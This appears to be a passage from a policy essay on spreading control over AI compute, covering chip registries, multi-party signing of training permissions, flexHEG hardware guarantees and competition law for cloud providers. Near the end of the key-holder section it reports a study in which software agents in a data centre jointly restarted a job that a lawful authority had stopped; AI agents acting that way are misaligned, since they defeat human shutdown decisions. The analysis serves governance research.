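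A national registry has stronger legal backing, and a country could keep one for its own purposes. The UK, for example, could require every data centre on its territory to register large clusters, whoever owned them. It would then know how much compute American companies controlled in Britain without asking the US government. It could not find chips that had left the country, and its records would be only as accurate as its inspections.

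### Privacy, sovereignty and a shared registry

A list of chips is commercially and militarily sensitive because the size of a new cluster reveals a developer's plans and its address helps thieves and saboteurs. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that built-in location verification would weaken the security of systems that use American chips, including those of allies. Attackers can probe any firmware that answers outside messages, and a hospital or defence ministry may not want its chips on the internet at all.

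A registry can do less harm if it collects only what each purpose requires. Enforcing a cap on holdings requires each owner's total. Checking for smuggling requires the country each chip is in, and timing a chip's replies to pings can sometimes confirm this without revealing the address. Only inspectors need the address, and they can visit sites that stay offline and can't be pinged. None of these uses requires a record of what the chips are computing.

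Exempting small owners would protect many universities and start-ups, but it could also leave many chips unrecorded. If the registry ignored anyone with 16 chips or fewer, 6,250 owners could together hold 100,000 chips without appearing in it. The exemption is fairly safe only while it remains difficult to train one model on chips spread across so many owners.

Sovereignty is harder to deal with than privacy. A country that depends on imported chips has good reason to object if a foreign government lists that country's computers but shares nothing about its own. Technical safeguards do not address this objection, but requiring every member, including the United States, to register its chips and accept the same inspections would at least partly address it.

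Under a shared system, each government could keep its own registry while a joint body compared the totals with what the factories had shipped. The joint body could publish each large owner's total and keep the detailed entries encrypted, with the key divided so that any three of five members could decrypt an entry together. No single member could browse the others' records or block an investigation. Three allies could still act against the other two, so the choice of members would matter as much as the cryptography.

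Ansari reviews several proposals for international institutions of this kind, including an AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. He argues that the hardware should meet a similar standard. Tampering should leave evidence that an inspector will find, even if the hardware can't prevent it. This is easier than making tampering impossible, but it works only if the other members respond when a seal is broken.

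To verify a treaty against large training runs, inspectors would have to count the chips and also show that the registered ones had not done the forbidden work. One approach in Scher and Thiergart is to add up all the hours the chips could have worked, subtract the hours inspectors can explain, and check that too few remain for a violation. A country with 100,000 H100s has 876 million chip-hours a year. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 70 million, so inspectors would have to explain 92% of the total. If the limit were 10²⁴ FLOP, as in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement, they would have to explain more than 99.9%.

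Scher and Thiergart think that most of the technical tools for this need years of research, but that physical access can often substitute for them. They assume strong political will on all sides. A joint registry also needs chip factories to report honestly. Most advanced AI chips come from Taiwan, which is not a member of the United Nations and which China claims as its territory. China's factories would have to take part as well. Leaving them out would create only a small gap for now, because China still makes far less AI compute than Nvidia sells, but the gap would grow as China builds more factories.

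## Can chips be built to need the consent of several parties?

Multi-party authorisation is a design in which a chip or cluster does certain work only if a set number of separate key holders approve. This could let key holders stop a training run, which a registry of chip locations cannot do. The cryptography is well understood, but building a chip whose owner cannot bypass the check is much harder, as is choosing key holders whom rival countries will accept.

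### How a chip would ask for permission

The basic tool is the digital signature, which a chip registry would also use. Here outside bodies sign with their private keys, and the chip's hardware checks the signatures. Suppose a company wants to start a large training run and five outside bodies hold keys:

1. The company sends the five bodies a description of the job, including the chips it will use and the total FLOP.
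2. Each body that agrees signs a permission naming those chips, the limit and an expiry date.
3. The company loads the signed permission onto its cluster. A small secure processor beside each AI chip checks the signatures against a list of public keys.
4. If enough signatures are valid, the secure processor lets the AI chip work until the permission runs out.

A chip stops working when its permission expires, so it can be switched off by refusing to renew the permission. An owner who controls the network could block a message telling the chips to stop, but that wouldn't extend their permissions. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, therefore consider refusing renewal the only reliable way to switch off a chip remotely. The chips don't need an internet connection, since the owner's staff can bring in each new permission by hand.

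Long permissions weaken this control. A cluster of 50,000 H100s needs about two months for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, so a three-month permission would cover the whole run even if the key holders changed their minds the day after signing. Short permissions create more work for the owner and more chances for something to go wrong.

A permission could instead cover a fixed amount of computation. Ansari describes a design with thousands of security blocks spread across the chip. Each block counts down an allowance and stops part of the chip when the allowance reaches zero. Ten thousand blocks of 40,000 transistors each would use 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100.

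The secure processor can check in two ways that enough holders agreed. The simpler way is to count signatures. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) includes a program of about 20 lines that does this. It ignores unknown and repeated signers and accepts the permission once it has valid signatures from k of the n listed holders.

The other way is a threshold signature, in which each holder has a share of a single private key. Any k shares can produce a valid signature, while k − 1 shares reveal nothing about the key. The idea comes from geometry. Two points determine a straight line, but infinitely many lines pass through one point. If the secret is the height at which a line crosses the vertical axis, and each holder knows a different point on that line, any two holders can work out the secret and one alone learns nothing. Using a curve that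 takes three points to determine raises the requirement to three holders, and higher thresholds work the same way. In a threshold signature, the holders combine partial results without ever assembling the whole key.

The chip needs only one public key to check a threshold signature, but the signature usually does not show which parties signed. Separate signatures are better if the public should know which governments approved a run.

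### How many holders can approve, and how many can block?

Under a k-of-n rule, any k of the n holders can approve a job. To find how many can block one, suppose that b holders refuse. The other n − b can still approve if there are at least k of them, so the refusal works only when

n − b < k, which means b ≥ n − k + 1

When approval requires k of n holders, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) gives the number needed to block it as n − k, which is one too few. If exactly n − k holders refuse, the remaining k can still approve.

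The two numbers, k to approve and n − k + 1 to block, always add up to n + 1. Raising k by one therefore means it takes one more holder to capture the system and one fewer to deadlock it. The table shows this for five holders, assuming that each has a 10% chance of wrongly approving a dangerous job and a 10% chance of failing to approve a harmless one, independently of the others.

| Rule | Holders needed to approve | Holders needed to block | Chance that a dangerous job passes | Chance that a harmless job fails |
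|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 1 | 5 | 41% | 0.001% |
| 2 of 5 | 2 | 4 | 8% | 0.05% |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 4 | 2 | 0.05% | 8% |
| 5 of 5 | 5 | 1 | 0.001% | 41% |

Under a 3-of-5 rule, criminals who stole two keys still couldn't approve a job, and work could continue if two holders lost their keys. A 5-of-5 rule lets every holder veto any job, but one lost key or diplomatic quarrel stops all of them. The last holder to sign could also demand almost anything in return. A unanimous rule might suit a rare and very dangerous kind of training run, but it would be a poor way to renew a cloud company's everyday permissions.

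The percentages depend heavily on whether the holders act independently. If three of the five holders are close allies who always vote together, a 3-of-5 rule lets them approve or block anything, and the other two keys have no effect. In the earlier example of a company that needs six of nine outside holders to approve its largest jobs, any four can block a job, so it matters whether four of them answer to the same government.

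### What happens when permissions lapse

If chips shut down completely when their licence expires, any group large enough to block a renewal can switch off everything that runs on them, including a hospital's software. The damage is smaller if the chips only slow down. Ansari cites a scheme from RAND, an American research institute, in which an expired licence cuts a chip to 1% of its speed, so a cluster of 10,000 chips would do the work of 100.

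Petrie and colleagues suggest a "baseline ruleset" that works like a bill of rights for computing. Even without current permission from the key holders, a small cluster could run whatever its owner wanted, and a larger one could run jobs the key holders had approved in advance, such as a model already judged safe. This would limit what a key holder could gain by refusing to sign. But a mistake in the baseline rules would be very hard to correct, because owners who benefited from it could decline the update.

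Another option is to make it easier to extend old permissions than to introduce new rules. In Aarne and Petrie's basic scheme, every approver must sign a rule change, but a majority, or even one approver, can extend the current rules. If one signature is enough, a state could publicly agree to stricter rules and then secretly extend the old ones for its own data centres. Requiring a majority makes that harder but brings back the risk that some approvers will threaten to disable another's chips. Under a 2-of-3 rule, any two could do this by refusing to sign an extension and letting the third's permissions lapse.

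### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

The most detailed plan for such chips is flexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantees). David Dalrymple, known as "davidad", developed the original concept, and the British research funder ARIA commissioned a three-part study of it in 2025. Al Ramiah and colleagues, who want to use it for their global pause button, describe it as still conceptual.

A flexHEG device has two main parts besides the AI chip. The guarantee processor monitors the chip, checks its activity against a set of rules, and signs statements about the result. The secure enclosure surrounds the chip and the processor, and either reveals tampering or responds to it by erasing secret keys or permanently disabling the chip. The designers want to publish the plans so that rival states can look for hidden weaknesses.

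For an early version, Petrie and Aarne favour building the guarantee processor into the network card, which handles the data a server sends to other servers. Owners could fit such a card to existing machines, and a large training run must use the network.

To enforce a limit on training compute, the processors have to add up work done on thousands of chips without counting any of it twice. Suppose chip A does 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which does 1,000 more and sends it back. If each message carried only a running total, A would add B's 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000. Petrie and Aarne solve this by having each message list every chip that contributed and how much it did, so A doesn't count its own 2,000 again and gets the correct total of 3,000. For a million chips, the list would be about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the gigabytes that chips in a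 cluster normally exchange.

The processor can enforce a rule about anything it can measure. FlexHEG chips could refuse to continue a run above a certain size, require safety tests during training and stop if the model fails them, or keep a finished model from leaving approved chips. They could not enforce a rule about intentions, because a model that searches a program for security flaws does the same computation whether its user plans to fix the flaws or exploit them.

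Enforcement is optional, since an owner could use the device only to prove, for example, that training a model took less than 10²⁶ FLOP, without revealing anything else about the training. The owner could also make a binding commitment by placing its own chips under a rule that it cannot remove for a fixed period. Two competing companies could each commit to a limit on condition that the other did the same, without having to accept an outside regulator.

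Aarne and Petrie propose international uses of flexHEG chips against four dangers: criminals and terrorists getting hold of powerful models, developers losing control of their AI, armies deploying unreliable systems, and one country gaining so much power that others feel threatened. Their proposal for the last danger is the most relevant to spreading control. A leading country could place its best model on another country's flexHEG chips. The second country could use the model privately, without the first being able to withdraw it, but could not copy it or remove its safeguards. Countries could also give each other a veto over very large training runs, which would give those that had fallen behind some bargaining power.

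Aarne and Petrie think that verification alone would probably be a more stable basis for an agreement than rules enforced by the chips. If one country secretly found a way around enforced rules, everyone else's chips would still obey them, and that country could refuse to sign the update that would lift the restrictions on its rivals. Under a verification agreement, rivals who detected cheating could respond immediately.

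### Who can change the rules

AI changes quickly, so flexHEG rules would need regular updates. The guarantee processor would accept an update only if it had enough signatures, and would stop accepting the old version after a set time, perhaps three months. Minor changes could need fewer signatures than major ones.

An update can also change the list of people who may approve future updates. Under a 3-of-5 rule, three key holders could approve an update that removes the other two, then run the system alone. Changes to this list therefore need a higher threshold than ordinary updates, just as many countries make their constitutions harder to amend than their laws.

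Dalrymple's original vision offered stronger protection because the first set of rules would limit what later ones could do. No update could make chips report to the authorities, and no government would need to know who owned a chip or where it was. Petrie and colleagues concluded that early versions probably couldn't achieve this. Programmers would have to define "reporting to the authorities" precisely enough for a machine to recognise every form of it, in software that nobody could later correct. Early devices would also need physical inspections, and inspectors would need a list of owners and locations.

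A simpler protection is a ratchet that only allows rules to be loosened. Owners would never have to fear harsher rules, but the system would have to start out very strict, because nobody could add a restriction after discovering a new danger.

### The comparison with nuclear weapons

Heim and colleagues compare their cryptographic "start switch" to permissive action links, the coded locks on American nuclear weapons. The United States began fitting these locks in the early 1960s, partly because it kept weapons at bases in allied countries and wanted to prevent their use without the president's authority. Gomes makes the same comparison in arguing that no single government or company should control enforcement.

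The comparison works for the lock itself, since a weapon or chip in the wrong hands is useless without a code. It fails on who holds the codes, because permissive action links keep control within one government's chain of command. The United States also requires two people to act together at several points, but both work for the same president. Sharing keys among rival governments would do nearly the opposite, by taking the final decision away from the government that has the hardware.

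Locks are harder to engineer for AI chips than for US government weapons. The government wants the locks on its own weapons to work, and it guards the weapons against outsiders. An AI chip's lock has to hold against the owner, who keeps the chip in its own building for years and may have strong reasons to defeat the lock.

Nuclear weapons and AI chips are also used very differently. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so a lock that is slow to open does little harm in peacetime. AI chips earn money every hour, and a missed renewal could stop a whole company. A training run also produces a model that people can copy and run on other chips, so a single approval may have effects that no later refusal can undo unless the model stays locked to approved hardware.

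### How much of this exists?

In April 2026 Ansari published a taxonomy of 20 hardware-level mechanisms for governing AI. Seven are for monitoring what chips do, six for verifying claims about them, and seven for enforcing rules. He used four ratings, and gave each mechanism either a single rating or a split between two.

| Rating | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | Working systems or functional prototypes exist | Cloud billing records, on-site inspections, export controls |
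| Near-term | Needs engineering but no basic research | Customer checks, chip registries, location checks by software |
| Requires R&D | Plausible, but without a working prototype | Counting FLOP on the chip, flexHEG, built-in off switches |
| Speculative | A concept with no clear route to a product | Multi-party control of training runs, limits on links between chips built into the hardware |

The ratings are Ansari's own reading of published work, not based on tests or a survey of engineers, and companies or intelligence agencies may have made more progress in private. By these ratings, most of the tools that are ready depend on a government's authority over companies in its own territory, while several tools that rivals would need for a treaty do not exist yet.

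Multi-party control has the lowest rating even though the program that counts signatures is short. Ansari's open questions are mostly about who looks after the keys, what happens if a holder does not answer, how to choose the holders, and how much delay the approvals would add. Multi-party control would also need a secure chip to run on, and flexHEG still requires research.

Nvidia's H100 already has some of the parts such a chip would need. The factory puts a secret key into each chip, and before starting, the chip checks that its basic software carries Nvidia's signature. It can sign a report on its state for someone else to verify, and it has counters for operations, memory use and data traffic. Nvidia built these features to protect cloud customers and help programmers find faults, so it assumed that the chip's owner would not try to defeat them. The H100's protected mode was also not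 ready to cover a training run across thousands of chips, although Nvidia had said it would extend the mode's coverage in later products.

Petrie and Aarne estimate that building guarantee processors into all the leading chip designs would take one to four years, and that the new chips would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to displace older ones in frontier development. If manufacturers started at the beginning of 2027, the transition would finish between late 2030 and late 2034. Adding parts to existing servers could be faster, taking two to four years if it went smoothly. Petrie and Aarne had hoped for large-scale deployment by 2027, so that the chips would be in the data centres companies are building this decade.

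### Tampering and older chips

No enclosure will keep out a determined government forever. Makers of banking and encryption hardware have decades of experience with tamper protection, but their devices are small and produce little heat. An AI chip needs heavy cooling and regular maintenance. Petrie and Aarne found only four products with the highest rating under the main US security standard, and they were unsure how well even those would resist a state.

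Imperfect protection can still be useful. Ansari argues that protection against companies and criminals only has to make cheating cost more than compliance, while protection against states can depend on inspectors finding the evidence that tampering leaves. As with location checks, a software flaw that works on every chip or a weakness added at the factory is more dangerous than a physical attack on one chip at a time.

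Older chips are a more certain problem, since none will need permission to run unless their owners agree to modify them. If the world's AI compute kept growing 2.6-fold a year from 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and every chip made after 2028 had a guarantee processor, the new chips would supply 94% of all compute by the end of 2031. But if nobody had retired the older chips, they would still amount to about 350 million H100-equivalents, more than 17 times the world's total at the end of 2025.

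How much the older chips matter depends on the goal. Gomes compares the transition to the phase-out of ozone-destroying chemicals, in which stricter rules for new production worked even though old equipment stayed in use for years. This approach works well for governing the strongest models of the day, which will need the newest and largest clusters, but poorly for a permanent ban on models above a fixed level of ability, because better algorithms would keep increasing what the old chips can do. Aarne and Petrie would register the older data-centre chips and convert some of them, but expect to exempt most consumer graphics cards.

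### Who would hold the keys?

Aarne and Petrie expect the main key holders to be large states, because a state that can make or buy chips elsewhere will not join a system in which others can outvote it on important questions. Smaller countries could share one key as a bloc, and a few multinational companies might be powerful enough to demand a vote. But if every large state has a veto, new safety rules can be no stricter than the most lenient large state will accept.

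The number of governments that must license a chip also affects whom the system protects. If a licence from any one of five governments is enough, an owner loses its compute only when all five refuse. This protects an unpopular country or company well, but it lets a single lenient government approve a dangerous run. If all five must sign, any one of them can block a dangerous run, but it can also deny an owner its compute. A sensible system would probably require one signature for ordinary work and several for the largest training runs.

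Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, wants regional attestation authorities under bodies such as the African Union, the Southeast Asian group ASEAN and the South American group Mercosur. These authorities would check the signed reports from chips in their region, settle disputes and adapt standards to local law. Countries with too little expertise to do this alone could pool what they have, as they already do in the regional registries that allocate internet addresses. Gomes warns that without these authorities, poorer countries would use chips that report to institutions they have no part in running.

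Checking reports gives a regional authority much less power than holding a key. The authority could show that a Brazilian data centre had followed the rules, but if US officials issued the permissions, they could ignore the finding and let the permissions lapse. A key would give the region a vote, though under a 3-of-5 rule that vote decides the outcome only when the other four holders split two against two. They will seldom split that way if they are the United States and three close allies.

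A deeper objection is that the countries that design and make chips would keep the real power no matter who held the keys. They could refuse to sell the next generation of chips, or tamper with the list of keys at the factory. They could also go back to making chips without guarantee processors for themselves, and Aarne and Petrie accept that no software rule could prevent this. Gomes concedes that governing hardware leaves chip-making concentrated, but hopes to turn that concentration into a point where others can check compliance.

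The best technical defenses are against tampering at the factory. Two rival blocs could each supply a guarantee processor for the same device, which would work only if both processors agreed. Aarne and Petrie suggest this might raise the cost of the protection from 5% to 10% of the chip's price, or from about $1,750 to $3,500 on a $35,000 chip. An international body could also pick finished devices at random and take them apart. If it tested one in a thousand, it would have a 63% chance of catching at least one of 1,000 compromised devices.

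Holding a key would protect the chips a country already has, because the seller could no longer switch them off alone, but no cryptography can force the seller to keep selling chips. This protection is useful to a government that fears a sudden cut-off, though it loses value as the chips age. On Petrie and Aarne's figures, the chips would stop being useful for frontier development within about four years of a new generation's launch.

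It is also unclear why the United States would agree. Gomes argues that chip companies would prefer one international standard to many national ones, and that verified chips could be sold in more countries. Those are good reasons for Nvidia, but weaker ones for a government that already controls exports by itself and has used that power to bargain, since sharing the keys would mean giving some of it up. Ansari expects many importing countries to reject any chip that one foreign state can disable, and Gomes cites a warning that even allies might avoid such chips. Other governments therefore have most reason to refuse the version most acceptable to Washington, in which the United States alone can disable the chips.

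Gomes would add safeguards against abuse by the key holders: public logs of every licence and refusal, rules that expire unless the members renew them, and seats for civil society groups with the right to challenge decisions. The logs would let outsiders see whether one country's applications kept failing, but would not force any key holder to sign.

A refusal also has to hold inside the data centre, where software agents increasingly do the work of human operators. In *Compute-Sovereignty Capture*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) worked through a small model of a cluster with such agents by hand. They found that agents in the model, each acting within its own permissions, could together restart a job that a lawful authority had stopped.

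## Can competition law open up the market for compute?

Using competition law requires no new hardware or treaty. Authorities in the United States, the EU and the UK can already block mergers and act against firms that abuse a dominant position. The EU and the UK also have newer laws that let them set rules for very large technology companies in advance. In December 2026 the EU applied its law to cloud computing for the first time, covering Amazon and Microsoft. The rules mainly make it easier for customers to leave a cloud provider, and don't require either company to supply anyone with AI chips.

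### How power over compute becomes power over AI

A firm that only rented out chips would want every AI developer as a customer. A firm that also builds models may do better by turning some of them away. Suppose a cloud owner makes $1 billion a year from renting chips to a rival developer. Without the chips the rival would lose $4 billion a year in profit, and a fraction d of that would pass to the owner's own model business as customers moved over. If the owner also holds a share s of the rival, cutting it off pays when

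4d > 1 + 4s

If the owner has no stake in the rival, refusing to rent to it is profitable once the owner would capture more than 25% of the rival's lost profit. With a 15% stake, the threshold rises to 40%. In a shortage, the owner could rent the same chips to someone else at the same price, so it would lose no rent and the 1 drops out of the formula. A 15% stake then protects the rival only if the owner would capture less than 15% of the rival's lost profit, and a rival in which the owner has no stake has no protection.

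A cloud provider with a stake in an AI developer is less likely to deny that developer compute, but it also has a reason to disadvantage the developer's competitors. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, examined three such partnerships. Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, while Amazon and Google had invested $8 billion and $2.55 billion in Anthropic, respectively. The FTC notes that all three investors also develop their own AI models.

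The FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) is a staff study based partly on internal documents that the companies had to hand over. It found that the developers had to spend a large part of the money they received on the investor's own cloud, which makes the investment cheaper than it looks. The contracts are confidential, so the figures in this example are invented. If a cloud owner invests $1 billion, gets $800 million back in cloud spending and pays $400 million to provide that service, its stake costs $600 million. An investor without a cloud would have to pay the full $1 billion for the same stake.

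The investors also received a share of the developers' revenue and, in some cases, exclusive or preferential treatment. At least one investor could advise its partner and received advance notice of important decisions. Microsoft had an observer on OpenAI's board until 2024, and one person sat on both companies' boards for over three years. Amazon and Google reportedly held only non-voting shares in Anthropic, but a supplier can get sensitive information without a vote. FTC staff found that cloud partners could see developers' financial results, customer usage and details of how they built their models, which might help the partners build competing products. In return, the developers got discounted compute, and both sides planned to design chips together.

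The study describes the partnerships as they stood in September 2024 and takes no position on whether anyone broke the law. Some terms have since changed. In October 2025 Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's compute, which left OpenAI freer to use other suppliers, but OpenAI also committed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services.

Nvidia has a different kind of power, because it also sells the network equipment and software that make its chips useful in a cluster. If Nvidia charged $33,000 for a chip alone and $34,000 for a chip with networking, a buyer who needed the chip would pay only $1,000 more for the networking. A rival whose networking costs $3,000 to make couldn't compete with that. Buyers would get a discount in the short run, but a company that makes only networking equipment may not survive as an alternative.

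### What each remedy would change

The law professors Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman want governments to regulate the structure of the AI industry as well as its products. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Narechania and Sitaraman, 2024) finds that layers of the industry, such as chips and cloud services, are concentrated, and that some firms are strong in several layers. Their earlier brief, *Antimonopoly Tools for Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Sitaraman and Narechania, 2023), warns that monopoly can chill investment, harm users and threaten national security and resilience. A Microsoft outage that hit hospitals, schools and police forces in November 2026 illustrated the last danger.

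American governments have long regulated railways, telephones and electricity with this aim, usually by requiring equal service or barring network owners from related businesses. The main remedies for compute would affect the three parts of control differently.

| Remedy | Ownership of chips | Access to chips | Decision rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merger review | Stops some purchases of rivals | Little direct change | Can stop a supplier from taking control of a developer |
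| Equal-access duty | No change | Rivals get comparable chips and terms | The owner loses part of its right to refuse |
| Separating cloud from models | The same chips under an owner with no models to favour | Fewer reasons to favour one developer | The owner can still refuse |
| Switching rules | No change | Customers can move more easily | A threat to cut off a customer is weaker |

Merger review has worked best against purchases of whole companies. Nvidia abandoned its plan to buy the chip designer Arm in 2022 after the FTC sued to stop it. Partnerships are harder to bring under merger review. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) looked at all three that the FTC studied, and by March 2025 had decided that none qualified for a full merger investigation. Merger review also doesn't apply when a company grows by building its own capacity. Google, for example, got most of its compute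 by designing its own chips and paying factories to make them.

An equal-access duty would require a cloud owner to serve rival developers on the same terms as its own AI lab. Equal prices alone would achieve little. If an hour on a chip costs the owner $1.50 and it charges everyone $3, the extra $1.50 is a real expense for an outside developer but stays within the company when the owner's lab pays it. A useful duty would also have to cover who gets the newest chips and who waits in a shortage. A regulator could make the owner divide new chips in proportion to orders, but the owner's lab could then get a larger share by ordering twice what it needed.

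Current competition law rarely requires a cloud provider to accept a customer. American courts generally let even a monopolist choose its customers, and European courts usually require proof that a rival can't do without the supply. That is hard to prove about any one provider when there are five hyperscalers. A new duty to supply compute would need exceptions, because export rules already make cloud providers turn some customers away and a provider should be able to refuse a dangerous job. A provider could misuse a broad safety exception against a competitor, so someone outside the company would have to review its refusals.

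Separation would remove the conflict of interest. A 1906 US law barred railways from carrying most goods they produced themselves, so that they couldn't favour their own coal over a competitor's. A similar rule for AI would make Google choose between its cloud business and Google DeepMind. Amazon and Microsoft would have to give up their own models, and perhaps their stakes in Anthropic and OpenAI. SpaceX would face the same choice now that it rents a large data centre to Anthropic while training its own models.

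Opponents of separation can fairly say that integration makes better products, since Google can design its chips around the needs of its own AI lab. But the FTC study found separate companies planning chips together under contract, so some of this benefit would remain after a split. A stronger objection is that a separated cloud owner could still raise prices for every developer at once, or suspend any one of them.

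### Free switching and its limits

Switching rules are the most advanced of these remedies. The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, gives cloud customers the right to leave with no more than two months' notice. Providers have 30 days to complete the move, or longer if 30 days is technically impossible. From 12 January 2027 they may no longer charge for switching, including for transferring data. GeekRadar's *The EU names AWS and Azure cloud gatekeepers* (2026) adds that moving an application remains hard even without the fee.

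The fee was never the main problem for a large AI developer, because it is small compared with the cost of computing power. At an assumed 5 cents per gigabyte, moving the roughly 40 terabytes of text for the 10-trillion-token training run described earlier would cost about $2,000, and moving a finished model of 1.1 terabytes would cost $55. Renting 10,000 H100s at $2.50 an hour each costs $25,000 an hour, so both transfers together would cost about as much as five minutes on the cluster. Even moving 10 petabytes of video would cost $500,000, or 20 hours' rent. The fees are a greater burden for a hospital or retailer that stores a lot of data and uses little computing power.

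Developers have bigger reasons to stay with their cloud provider. Their engineers may have spent months adapting software to one kind of chip. FTC staff warned that spending commitments and exclusivity clauses could make it harder to change suppliers or use several. The Data Act still permits penalties for ending a fixed-term contract early. In a shortage, a right to leave is also of little use if no other cloud has 10,000 chips free.

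### Where the cases stand in late 2026

The EU's Digital Markets Act sets rules for "gatekeepers", large platforms that businesses need to reach their customers. Platforms normally qualify by size, and one of the tests is having at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Cloud companies avoided designation because most of their business comes through corporate contracts, which makes individual users hard to count. The European Commission therefore opened special investigations into Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft's Azure in November 2025.

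AI was part of the European Commission's reasoning. In June, the Commission said in *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (2026) that AI tools and partnerships had become "a decisive factor in cloud procurement", and that the two companies kept much of the extra demand inside their own ecosystems. A partnership with a leading developer can therefore bring a cloud owner customers for its other products. On 8 December the Commission designated both services and gave the companies six months to comply (European Commission, *Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act*).

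Kirkwood (2026) explains in *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight* that designated companies must give users continuous access to their data in a portable form, and must not hinder them from switching between software services offered through the cloud. Fines can reach 10% of worldwide annual turnover. But few of the Act's other rules suit cloud computing. For example, its duty to offer fair and equal terms of access covers app stores, search engines and social networks, but not the cloud. A third investigation, into whether the Act can deal with unfair practices in the cloud, is still open. It may matter more than the designations for spreading control over compute, because it could lead to duties written for cloud owners.

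Amazon will challenge its designation as a gatekeeper in court, and Microsoft complains that the Commission ignored Google Cloud's growing power, according to Foo (2026), in *Amazon and Microsoft ordered to comply with EU’s Big Tech gatekeeper rules*. Microsoft's complaint is reasonable if the concern is AI, since Google owns more AI compute than anyone. The Commission chose the two largest cloud providers in the EU, and size in that market is a sensible measure of how many businesses depend on a provider but a poor measure of who controls frontier compute. Woollacott (2026), in *AWS and Microsoft ordered to bring cloud services in line with DMA*, notes that AWS had also argued in June that designation could deter investment and innovation in Europe. The Open Markets Institute, a campaign group against monopolies, supports the designations, and in *Levelling The Playing Field for Cloud Services*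 it accuses the two companies of locking in customers and extracting excessive profits from European businesses and governments.

The UK has moved more slowly. The CMA began a cloud inquiry in October 2023 and concluded in July 2025 that "competition is not working well", DCD reported. The inquiry group recommended that the CMA consider giving AWS and Microsoft "strategic market status", which would let it write rules for each company. In October 2026 the CMA said both had cut switching fees but needed to do more (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK watchdog says AWS and Microsoft must do more*). It did not open the full cloud investigation but is keeping the option under review, according to Reuters' *AWS, Microsoft can do more to address cloud services barriers* (2026). In November it asked developers for technical evidence on switching, with replies due by 3 December (EconoTimes, 2026, *U.K. CMA Seeks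 Evidence on Cloud Developers’ IAM and Kubernetes Use*).

The CMA has gone further against Microsoft's business software. Its *Proposed decision* (2026) would give Microsoft strategic market status for that software, with a final decision due by 13 February 2027. This could affect the cloud indirectly if Microsoft's licences make its programs more expensive to run on other companies' clouds. *Overwhelming support for Microsoft SMS designation in CMA responses* (Adshead, 2026) counts 25 organisations in favour. Google is a member of the Open Cloud Coalition, a prominent critic of Microsoft's licences. Large cloud owners often support rules that would mainly bind a competitor. This helps regulators gather evidence but does little to build support for rules that would bind all of them.

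In the United States, the FTC study led to no immediate action against the partnerships. Andrew Ferguson, a Republican commissioner who became the agency's chair three days after the study's release, had supported it only in part. In his *Concurring and Dissenting Statement* (Ferguson, 2025), he called AI a possible "driving force for innovation" and economic growth. That August, the law firm Troutman wrote in *Cloud and Competition Policy* (2025) that the study's significance under the Trump administration remained uncertain.

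Inquiries into Nvidia have also become part of international politics, and a competition case against a company this important can start or stop for reasons that have little to do with competition. French officials searched Nvidia's offices in 2023, and in 2024 American officials were reportedly examining whether it penalised customers who bought rival chips. In September 2025 China's market regulator announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken the conditions China set when it approved the purchase of Mellanox, a maker of network equipment. Two months later the White House said that China had agreed to end its competition investigations of American chip companies as part of a trade truce.

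### Would more competition mean less concentrated control?

Some concentration may be efficient. Jai Vipra and Anton Korinek argue in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) that the most capable models tend towards natural monopoly, a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than several. Developing a model costs a great deal, while serving another customer costs little. If F is the yearly cost of development, c the cost of serving each unit and q the number of units sold, the average cost is

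F / q + c

Suppose research costs a developer $10 billion, supplying each unit of a million tokens costs another $1, and customers buy 10 billion units a year. One developer could supply them all at an average cost of $2 a unit. Five equal developers would each sell 2 billion units at an average cost of $6, because each has to pay for its own research. Customers would still be better off with five developers charging $6 than with a monopolist charging $8. Vipra and Korinek therefore want authorities to keep the market open to challengers, stop a monopoly in models from spreading into the businesses that use them, and regulate the quality and safety of the strongest models.

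Narechania shares some of this view. *Written Material*, a set of notes on an interview with him, describes rising costs pushing AI towards a natural monopoly or a market with very few firms. The Chinese company DeepSeek is the usual counterexample. Sitaraman says in *Antimonopoly and Artificial Intelligence* that its model matched or beat the American giants' models with a fraction of their resources. But large companies can also copy efficient methods and apply them on far more chips.

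The efficiency argument is much weaker for owning chips than for developing models. A company needs a large cluster to train a model, but it doesn't need to own many of them. Google's 5 million H100-equivalents would make 16 clusters the size of SpaceX's Colossus 1. If a break-up divided them among 16 owners, the owners would lose some bulk discounts and have to share the cost of designing chips, but each could still have a cluster big enough for very large training runs. No authority has proposed a break-up on this scale.

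Even splitting each hyperscaler in two would leave control in few hands. A Brazilian developer would have ten suppliers to choose from, but the US government could still order all of them to refuse it service. Competition law can reduce a company's power over its customers, but it was not designed to reduce a government's power over companies. To protect themselves from such orders, countries would need compute of their own.

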